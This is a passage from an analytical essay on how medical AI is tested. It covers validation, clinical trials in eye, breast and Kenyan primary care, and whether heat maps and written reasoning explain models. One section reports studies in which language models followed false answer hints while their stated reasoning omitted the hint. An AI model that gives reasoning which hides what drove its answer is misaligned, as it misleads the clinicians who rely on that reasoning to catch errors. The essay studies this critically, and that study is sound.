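Nobody found any of these faults by noticing that patients were doing badly. Most of the models never reached patients, but Epic's did, and it had been on the market for about three years before the Michigan study appeared. A doctor who gets no alert can't know there should have been one, and without a comparison group a hospital can't tell which deaths a better alarm would have prevented.

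External validation is good at finding shortcuts that differ between hospitals but poor at finding those that are the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by putting a tube into the chest. A model could learn to detect the tube and do well at every hospital, but it would miss patients in the emergency department who have no tube yet. Testing only on untreated patients would expose this, as checking the timing did with sepsis. Both tests require someone who knows how hospitals work, though no one has to look inside the model.

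DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but the cases support a narrower requirement. The researchers discovered that markers mattered to the COVID-19 models by changing the markers and watching the output, without tracing the models' millions of weights. This identified the feature but left the model's mechanism unknown. In the asthma case, seeing the rule helped because doctors already understood enough of the disease mechanism to know that asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia.

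It is therefore reasonable to require developers to search for shortcuts, report what they tried, and test the model on information available when doctors have to decide. The search can fail, as it did for Gichoya's team with race, and finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Heat maps and similar methods also have problems. But a rule that admitted only readable models would have done badly with sepsis. It could have admitted Epic's first model, unless someone had noticed antibiotics among the inputs and seen why that mattered. It would have excluded the second model, which worked better at all four health systems.

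## Evidence from patients before release

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers showed how many cases it missed. A trial with patients before release can reveal such problems sooner. Whether a system passes depends heavily on what the trial compares it with.

### Compared with whom?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if untreated. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. It cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that count as disease under a standard grading of photographs. The paper's own AI system found 87%.

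Suppose that 1,000 people have the disease. The performance bar then depends on who or what the system has to match:

| Comparator | Cases found out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Current care, if half of patients have an exam and doctors find 73% of cases | 365 |
| An ophthalmologist for every patient, finding 33% | 330 |
| An ophthalmologist for every patient, finding 73% | 730 |
| A specialist centre where trained graders read detailed photographs | 1,000, by definition |
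| The AI system, if every patient has photographs taken | 872 |

A much worse system that found only 40% of cases would still do better than current care here if everyone used it. No system could score higher than the specialist centre, because the centre's answers count as the truth, so any disagreement counts as the system's mistake.

A trial can also compare the tool alone with clinicians using it, which matters most when a company wants to remove the clinician. If doctors with the tool do better than the tool alone, removing them would make care worse, even if the tool alone beats doctors who work without it. For a tool that only assists, the useful comparison is between clinicians with and without it. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind.

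The best default is to compare the tool with the care that patients would otherwise get in the same place. Where there is no eye doctor, requiring a tool to match the best specialist leaves people undiagnosed. But this default also lets clinics with worse care adopt worse tools. Regulators or hospitals can limit this by setting a minimum standard that applies everywhere.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

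A superiority trial tests whether the new system is better than the comparator. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is at most slightly worse, and the designers must state beforehand how much worse they would accept, which is called the margin.

Every trial result comes with a 95% interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. *R* is the rate of bad outcomes with the tool divided by the rate without it. The whole interval for *R* must lie below 1 to show superiority, or below 1.2 to show non-inferiority with a 20% margin.

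A non-inferiority trial makes sense when the tool offers another benefit, such as less work for scarce staff. The margin is a judgement about how much risk to patients that benefit is worth. Small losses can add up. If a hospital replaces its system three times, and each new system has a 10% higher rate of bad outcomes than the last, each could pass a large enough trial with a 20% margin. The final rate of bad outcomes would be a third higher than the original.

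### A retinopathy system that works without a doctor

Abràmoff's team tested IDx-DR, which uses retinal photographs to detect more than mild retinopathy in primary care patients without a doctor checking the images. In 2017 the team enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics. Clinic staff with four hours of training took pictures for the AI system. Expert photographers then took more detailed ones for the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, whose graders did not know the system's results.

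Of the 819 people the team could fully analyse, 198 had the disease. The team had agreed with the FDA on figures for the performance it hoped for and for the lower level it had to rule out.

| | Hoped for | Had to rule out | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The system's measured sensitivity exceeded its target of 85%, as Abràmoff and colleagues say, but the confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could well be 83%. The trial did show that the true sensitivity is very probably above 75%.

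The analysis left out 33 people whose photographs the system could not read, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to about 83%. It also left out 40 people who had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the system was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%. But it caught 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy already threatened their sight.

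An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. The team's explanations for the ten-point drop include the clinic staff's poorer photographs and the reading centre's wider view of the retina, and a benchmark could not have shown the effect of either.

The trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. That is a reasonable shortcut for this disease because doctors already had good evidence that early detection works. But patients benefit only if they come in for the photographs and then for treatment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%.

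The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, in 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end. The system is less opaque than many because it has separate detectors for known signs of the disease, such as small bleeds, and another model that combines their outputs. It is therefore a good precedent for how to test an opaque model, but a weaker one for trusting a model whose features nobody can name.

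### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI as an aid to radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and helped them spot cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. This is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because some of those would never have caused trouble. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

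| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just within the 20% margin, so the AI group passed, but it would have failed with a 10% margin. The 20% margin allowed up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

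The news site ecancer overstated the evidence when it reported that AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The data are consistent with both a 35% fall and an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues report fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89), but only as a descriptive result.

The evidence for a rise in sensitivity is stronger. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the sensitivities imply about 338 and 262 cancers found at screening. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) mentions an earlier analysis with a matching 29% increase in detection. So screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so either would have appeared at a later screening, in which case the women gained time, or might never have caused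 symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules where they started, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

ICT&health also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. A non-inferiority trial can show similar safety with much less work, which is a strong case for using the tool. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support letting the software work alone.

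### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, at several points in a visit. The tool shows green if nothing seems wrong, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a possible danger. The officer must read a red alert before going on but may ignore its advice.

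*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 in all. Independent doctors judged from the records that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff at Penda and OpenAI ran the study.

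A more independent randomised trial followed, funded by the Gates Foundation. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave 52 officers access to the tool and left 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures over the next 14 days. A case was a failure if the patient came back with the same problem, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

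| | With AI Consult (4,693 patients) | Without it (4,654 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result shows a clear effect. The direction probably changed because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, with one supplying 585 patients without the tool and only 90 with it.

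The trial was also too small to detect a modest reduction in failures. The team had planned it to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 32,000 patients, with the same allowance for patients who share an officer.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasises a different result, that experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used the tool. But the experts were judging written notes, and officers could copy the model's suggestions into them, so the notes may have improved more than the care. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever or at treating high blood pressure. They did spend about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered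 the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

There are other reasons why fewer errors might not mean healthier patients. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so correcting a mistake will often make no difference within two weeks. Officers also fully followed the advice in red alerts in only 19.5% of the cases the experts reviewed, and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice to follow or ignore the advice was unjustified in 72% of these cases.

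AI Consult seems to improve what officers write down, but nobody has yet shown that it improves patients' health. Earlier research had linked correct diagnosis of retinopathy to better outcomes, but no such evidence links better notes to fewer treatment failures in primary care. A trial in primary care therefore has to measure patients' outcomes.

### How much a clean record proves

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but warn that their trial could not detect rare harms. The data on deaths and admissions are consistent with anything from a 70% fall in the odds to a near doubling.

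The limit of about 3 ÷ *n* for error-free benchmark cases applies to patients too. To see where it comes from, suppose each case has a chance *p* of a harmful error, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no such errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

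*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three.

| Cases without a harmful error | Highest error rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 98 | about 1 in 33 |
| 500 | about 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row is a real case from 2025, when Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had a chatbot called AMIE interview patients before urgent appointments while clinicians watched. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the clinicians did not have to stop any of the 98 conversations for safety, though they noted one invented statement and clarified something in five cases. This is encouraging, but as many as 1 in 33 conversations could still need stopping. The study also had no comparison group, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out, and Google's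 parent company paid for it.

A small audit can easily miss a problem. Penda's staff audited 100 outputs from an early version of AI Consult, could assess 99 and found none unsafe. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 11 unsafe and another 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two samples are not directly comparable, because the version had changed and the second included only red alerts. But if 1.1% of outputs are unsafe, a sample of 99 will contain no unsafe ones about one time in three.

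Ruling out a harmful error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no harmful errors, or about 4,700 cases if there is one. This calculation assumes that somebody notices every harmful error, which is optimistic when most of a model's serious errors are omissions. If the same few clinicians handle many of the cases, the cases are not independent, and the upper limit on the error rate is higher than calculated.

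Even a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would not show whether patients are better off, since clinicians also make harmful errors. Finding out requires a comparison group and far more patients. In Penda's control group, 17 of 4,654 patients died or went into hospital. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 120,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a 25% fall in that rate, even if each patient had a different clinician. Agweyu and colleagues likewise say that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

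### Three devices out of 1,357

Few AI devices on the American market have public evidence of how they affect patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, started with every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They searched the research database PubMed for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also looked for publications from the trials whose registrations are linked on the FDA's summary pages.

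| Devices | Number |
|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 |
| With a registered trial | 34 |
| With results posted in the trial registry | 12 |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 |
| With a trial of patient-centred outcomes | 3 |

The last row includes only trials whose main outcome directly affected patients, such as death, stroke, hospital admission or poor quality of life. The main outcome in 28 of the 34 trials was accuracy or another indirect measure. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

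The title overstates what the method can show. The FDA's page might well omit a trial that began after the agency cleared a device, or one that independent researchers ran abroad. Abulibdeh and colleagues admit that they may have missed studies, and that they can't tell whether AI devices are any worse without the same count for devices that don't use AI. Their definition would also exclude the IDx-DR trial, which measured accuracy for a good reason. Software that only sharpens scans may not need a trial that measures deaths.

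*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* cites a higher but still low count, in which 3.2% of 1,016 authorised AI devices had high-quality clinical trials behind them. Even if ten times as many devices had patient-centred trials as Abulibdeh's team found, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

The team wants companies to run outcome trials after clearance with at least 2,000 patients. That would be too few for many tools. At Penda's failure rate of 2%, each group of 1,000 would have about 20 failures, and even a fall from 20 to 10 could be due to chance.

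### Are trials too slow?

Companies replace their models so often that a trial may describe a product nobody uses any more. In The Indian Express' *As AI enters healthcare, why docs and regulators grapple with safety*, Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation says a good randomised trial takes about six months to design, two years to run and 18 months to publish. He wants a middle way that still produces evidence but gives policymakers earlier signals.

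The Penda trial, which Brey's own foundation paid for, was much quicker. The trial's sponsor, PATH (2025), announced it in March 2025, and the team enrolled all its patients between 22 April and 16 July. At that rate, enrolling even the 32,000 patients needed to detect a smaller effect would take about nine months. The journal accepted the paper in June 2026, so most of the delay came after enrolment, and the team could have shortened it by publishing a preliminary report.

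Some trials have to run for years. The MASAI trial took almost five years from its first patient to its final results, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. Its researchers published early figures on workload and safety in 2023, which gave hospitals some evidence before the final results.

Results do go out of date, as the objection says. Agweyu and colleagues describe theirs as a snapshot, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the paper came out. A disappointing result for GPT-4o is weak evidence against a better model. But much of what the trial found concerns people, such as how often officers ignore a red alert, and their behaviour may change little when the model does. In the randomised study of chatbot use by members of the public, people with a chatbot were less likely to identify the right condition than people who used whatever they normally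 would at home. A co-author of that study says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

Hospitals can also keep the tested version until an update has at least matched it on stored cases. If an update changes how clinicians work, the hospital can give it to a random half of them and compare results, as Penda did with AI Consult. Once the tool is part of the record system, this comparison costs little more than an ordinary update.

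### Which patients benefit?

The philosophers Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote warn that a trial can leave it unclear which patients benefit. An average effect near zero might mean that a tool does nothing, or that it helps some patients and harms others.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi named Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and referred him to a specialist. The specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day. If she is right, the tool helped that child greatly, but one such case barely changes an average over thousands of visits for coughs and fevers. A rare case of harm would be just as hard to detect in that average.

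Subgroup analysis is of limited help because differences between subgroups are hard to detect. If a tool works better in one half of the patients than in the other, and the gap is as big as its average effect, detecting the gap takes about four times as many patients as detecting the average effect. Agweyu's team found no sign that the effect varied with age, type of illness or time of visit, but with only 196 failures in total, they could easily have missed a difference. Most companies don't report any subgroup analysis. Only nine of the 34 trials in Abulibdeh's review included one.

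Doctors can sometimes use a drug's mechanism to work out who is at risk, as they did with abacavir. They mostly can't do this with an opaque model, so the objection is stronger for AI. However, researchers testing a model have a record of exactly what it advised for each patient, and drug researchers have no equivalent. They can study the 42 outputs that experts judged at least somewhat unsafe, look for what those patients had in common, and then check whether the pattern holds in similar old records.

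The objection also doesn't justify skipping the trial, because a benchmark or a small audit shows even less about who benefits. For rare conditions, though, a trial of ordinary size will include too few patients to show this. Penda's trial included 491 babies under a year old. About one baby in a hundred is born with a heart defect, so probably about five of them had one.

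## Whether explanations make a system safer

No trial of ordinary size will show whether a tool helps babies with heart defects, so a clinician treating such a baby has to judge the tool's advice herself. Developers often add explanations to help clinicians do this, such as a coloured patch on an X-ray or a paragraph of reasons.

People who call explanations a safety feature may mean that the explanations accurately describe what the model did, that they help clinicians catch its mistakes, or that they improve patients' health. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, an accurate explanation might be too complicated for anyone to use. A doctor might also find a tumour because a false explanation made them look at a scan again.

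### How a heat map works

Grad-CAM is a widely used way to make a heat map. It relies on the fact that an image model usually turns an X-ray into a stack of coarse grids before it gives an answer. Each grid records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the picture. Nobody chose these patterns or gave them names, because they came out of training. The method has four steps:

1. Take the model's score for one finding, such as fluid around the lungs.
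2. For each grid, calculate how much the score would rise if the grid's values rose slightly. The average is the grid's importance, *w*.
3. In each square, multiply every grid's value, *A*, by that grid's importance and add up the results. Set negative totals to zero.
4. Stretch the result to the size of the X-ray and colour it, with the highest values in red.

In symbols, the heat in each square is:

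heat = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

Suppose there are only two grids, with importances of 0.5 and −0.2. In a square where their values are 3 and 2, the heat is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.1. In a square where their values are 0 and 4, the total is −0.8, so the square stays dark.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of heat map with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others outlined them independently. The team measured how well the heat maps and the second group's outlines matched the first group's. All seven methods did worse than the second group. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but in the preprint its overlap with the first group's outlines was about a quarter lower than the second group's. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated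 shapes, as expected, since its maps are built on a coarse grid.

The model detected medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.97, but the hottest point on the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either the heat map misidentified the areas the model used, or the model was using something elsewhere in the picture. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to tell which. Their test measures agreement with radiologists, so even a perfectly accurate heat map would fail it if the model relied on shortcuts.

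A heat map can also mislead when it agrees with a radiologist. If it highlights the cloudy part of a lung, it doesn't show whether the model is responding to the cloudiness or to a tube that crosses it. Researchers can find out by editing the images, as with the COVID-19 markers, and the heat map is useful for deciding what to edit first.

### Is written reasoning a record of the computation?

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which is called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this text is a true account of how the model got its answer. Two of its conditions are that the answer depends on the steps and that the text includes every factor that strongly influenced the answer.

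In one experiment, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Medical researchers still often treat a model's written reasoning as a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought, 35 of them about medicine. They judged that 14 of those 35 made claims that depend on the written steps matching the model's computation.

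*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three well-known models on 100 MedQA exam questions. One experiment added a false hint to each question, such as "The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Gave the wrong answer in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
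| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter that wrongly suggests a clot in the lung. If a model behaves the same way, its output will agree with the letter and list medical reasons without mentioning the letter. The doctor may then think she has two independent opinions when she has only one. The effect could be weaker, though, because a letter is less blunt than a hint like "the correct answer is option B".

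Another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is less convincing. For each step of the reasoning, they blacked out the words in the question that the step relied on, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They take this as a sign that the answers often did not depend on the steps. But one of their questions describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair, pale skin and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disease. A good doctor could make the same diagnosis with any one of those clues missing, and citing all four would not make her explanation false.

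They also report that deletions corrected a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers they made wrong. But there were many more right answers than wrong ones, and accuracy fell slightly in all three models, so the deletions made more answers wrong than they corrected.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the questions in ways that a doctor would notice. They turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", for example, or swapped a patient's age or sex. The results for 11 openly available models were roughly as follows (the 7.6% and 16.6% follow from their other figures):

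| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", and the model still wrote about the acute kind. That is a bad mistake for a medical tool, but it doesn't show that the reasoning misdescribed the computation. If the model ignored the word "chronic", an explanation that omits the word is accurate. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and judged that keeping the same answer was usually defensible.

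The 16.6% is more worrying for anyone who relies on the explanations, because in those cases the edit changed the answer and there was no sign of this in the reasoning.

The team also shortened, reordered and altered the written steps, and accuracy barely changed. Asking for an answer with no steps made little difference in most models. Xu and colleagues therefore call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer, not that it is false. Most of these models are small, and all are well behind the best models of 2026. The team could not examine the reasoning of the three commercial models it tested, because it had stored only their answers.

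Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful, because the computation is spread across the whole model and any short account has to leave things out. They also found that a hint the model never mentions can still act through the written steps by changing what the model writes next. When allowed to generate more text, the models mentioned the hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a fair correction to the hint experiments, but even if the explanation given to the doctor with the misleading letter was only incomplete, not unfaithful, it left out the fact she most needed.

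A model's written reasoning may matter more on harder problems. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) says that a model can solve a mysterious illness only by working through steps on the page, but that it explains an obvious abnormality on an X-ray out of learned habit. If this is right, written reasoning looks worse on exam questions than it would on a complicated patient. Developers can check by altering the steps in difficult cases and seeing whether the answers change.

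### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

The best-known test is a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw AI predictions for some cases, and a random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

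Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their accuracy without AI when they used a normal model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they used a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

An explanation of a biased model helps only if the clinician notices that the heat map highlights something odd, concludes that the model is unreliable, and overrules it. A clinician who assumes that the model has detected something subtle may notice the odd highlight but still trust the model. Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that there is still a lot to do to develop better explanation tools. Better tools might help, but the study does not support hospitals relying on current ones to protect patients from a faulty model.

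Studies of normally working models have had mixed results. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when the predictions came with heat maps. When an explanation led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The review also finds that clinicians generally like heat maps and find them easy to understand, so a survey of users would have made heat maps look much more helpful than the accuracy figures do.

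*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations. The explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's own, which may be why they helped. But 20 of the dermatologists did worse with them, while 34 did better.

Explanations can raise doctors' accuracy without helping them catch errors. If explanations only make doctors more willing to follow a model that is usually right, accuracy goes up, but that willingness would do harm in the cases where the model is wrong. A useful study therefore has to report those cases separately.

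Researchers can also test for persuasion by giving doctors false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons given for an insulin dose without telling the clinicians. If doctors had followed the shuffled reasons as readily as the real ones, something other than the content of the reasons must have persuaded them. The test covered only ten cases, which is too few to settle much, but it would be a good addition to larger studies.

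### Do patients do better?

In all of these studies, clinicians diagnosed written cases or images without treating or following any patients. The trials of AI in clinics and breast screening involved patients, but they tested whole systems, so they can't show what an explanation added.

A trial that isolated an explanation's effect on serious harm would have to be very large. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct diagnoses by 2.8 percentage points, as in the melanoma study, and one in ten of the extra correct diagnoses prevents a serious harm. If 5% of patients would otherwise suffer such a harm, the rate falls to 4.72%. A trial would need about 185,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference.

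Counting how many of the model's mistakes clinicians accept costs much less. If they accept 60% of wrong outputs without explanations and 45% with them, about 170 wrong outputs per group would probably be enough to detect the difference, as long as each one goes to a different clinician. It is reasonable to expect a company that sells explanations as a safety feature to run a study this size. The study would not prove that patients benefit, but if clinicians accepted as many mistakes with explanations as without, there would be little reason to expect a benefit.

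### Should anyone require explanations?

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue against requiring such explanations. An opaque model does not explain itself, so a rule requiring an explanation in practice requires a post hoc one. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports two of their reasons. One is that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding a model better than before. The other is that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and a doctor who saw this would start to doubt the device.

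Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a similar case in 2021. As Afolabi and colleagues summarise it, these explanation methods show which features influenced a prediction but not what the model has learned about them. People then imagine that the model reasons as they do and trust it too much.

Joshua Hatherley defended readable models in his earlier work with Sparrow and Howard, but he also thinks that post hoc explanations have their uses. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that these explanations only approximate what a model does. They claim three benefits all the same:

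- Users get a better working understanding of the system. A driver can learn that a car pulls to the left without knowing anything about its steering, and a doctor could similarly learn that a model's scores depend heavily on age.
- Doctors and AI together become more accurate. The melanoma study supports this, but the neurosurgeons gained less than one percentage point, and Jabbour's clinicians got no reliable protection.
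- Doctors can justify decisions that they base on AI.

The last benefit depends on whether the doctor is trying to justify the diagnosis or her trust in the model. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model reached it by copying similar cases. This seems right. If the explanation for the baby's diagnosis mentions silver hair, the doctor can check the baby's hair and look up the disease. She is checking an argument for the diagnosis, and it doesn't matter where the argument came from. But the explanation cannot justify trusting the model, because the wrong answers produced by the false hints also came with reasons. The argument may also leave out evidence against the diagnosis.

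Both sides could accept a rule that lets companies offer explanations but requires them to test those explanations before making claims about safety. The critics' strongest point is that companies could meet a general requirement to provide explanations by adding an untested heat map. What patients are owed is a separate question about consent.

### Using explanations to make discoveries

Explanations have already helped researchers learn about the body. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* started with a model that could tell male retinas from female ones. The researchers looked at visual explanations of its predictions and listed 14 possible differences. They tested all 14 on a separate set of photographs, where nine held up, and then tested those nine on another set, where five did.

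Nine of the 14 ideas that experts got from the explanations were unsupported. This is no problem for research, where the five good ideas are worth the effort of testing all 14. It would be a serious problem in a clinic, where a doctor who gets an idea from a heat map has one patient and no second set of photographs to test it on. The five differences are also facts about eyes, so accepting them requires no further trust in the model, although the model may not have used them.

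Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a model computes its output, as researchers did for the sum of 36 and 59. Simpler methods have shown that medical models contain information such as a patient's race or the centre that produced an image, but not whether a diagnosis depends on it.

Tracing a whole diagnosis would be much harder. Barez and colleagues say that the most detailed methods scale poorly to large models, while less demanding methods give only a rough picture or a correlation. Developers can also train models with sparse internal connections, which are easier to follow, but these models perform worse than ordinary models of the same size.

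### Developers, researchers and doctors

An odd-looking explanation is a kind of test result, and how often it reveals a real mistake depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose explanations look odd for 40% of a model's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. These rates are invented, but the pattern is general:

| In 1,000 cases | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
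| Wrong outputs with an odd explanation | 40 | 200 |
| Right outputs with an odd explanation | 90 | 50 |
| Share of odd explanations that reveal a mistake | 31% | 80% |

With the better model, a doctor who rejected every output with an odd explanation would discard 90 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. She could recheck those outputs instead, but more than two-thirds of them would be right, and she might stop checking.

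Explanations are much more useful to a developer with an early, faulty model, because most of the odd ones point to real mistakes and false leads only waste time. The developer can also look at hundreds of explanations together, which makes a repeated fault, such as reliance on a hospital's marker, much easier to spot, and can then edit the images to confirm it. The evidence for using explanations is therefore strongest in debugging. It is also strong for discovery when researchers test their ideas on new data.

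The evidence for using explanations in decisions about individual patients is weaker and varies by tool. The melanoma study supports trying dermatologist-like explanations in dermatology, but it provides little evidence about a chatbot's written reasons. The most useful feature of written reasons may be a link from each claim to the blood result or sentence in the notes it is based on, because a doctor can check those in seconds. The doctor would still need another way to notice what the explanation left out, such as examining the patient before reading it.

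## Trust, responsibility and consent

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to using an opaque model even if good trials had shown that it was accurate for the patients a hospital treats, because they think doctors owe patients more than a correct answer. Patients may also need someone they can trust, reasons for a decision, advice that fits their own values, and a way to challenge the result.

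### Can a patient trust a model?

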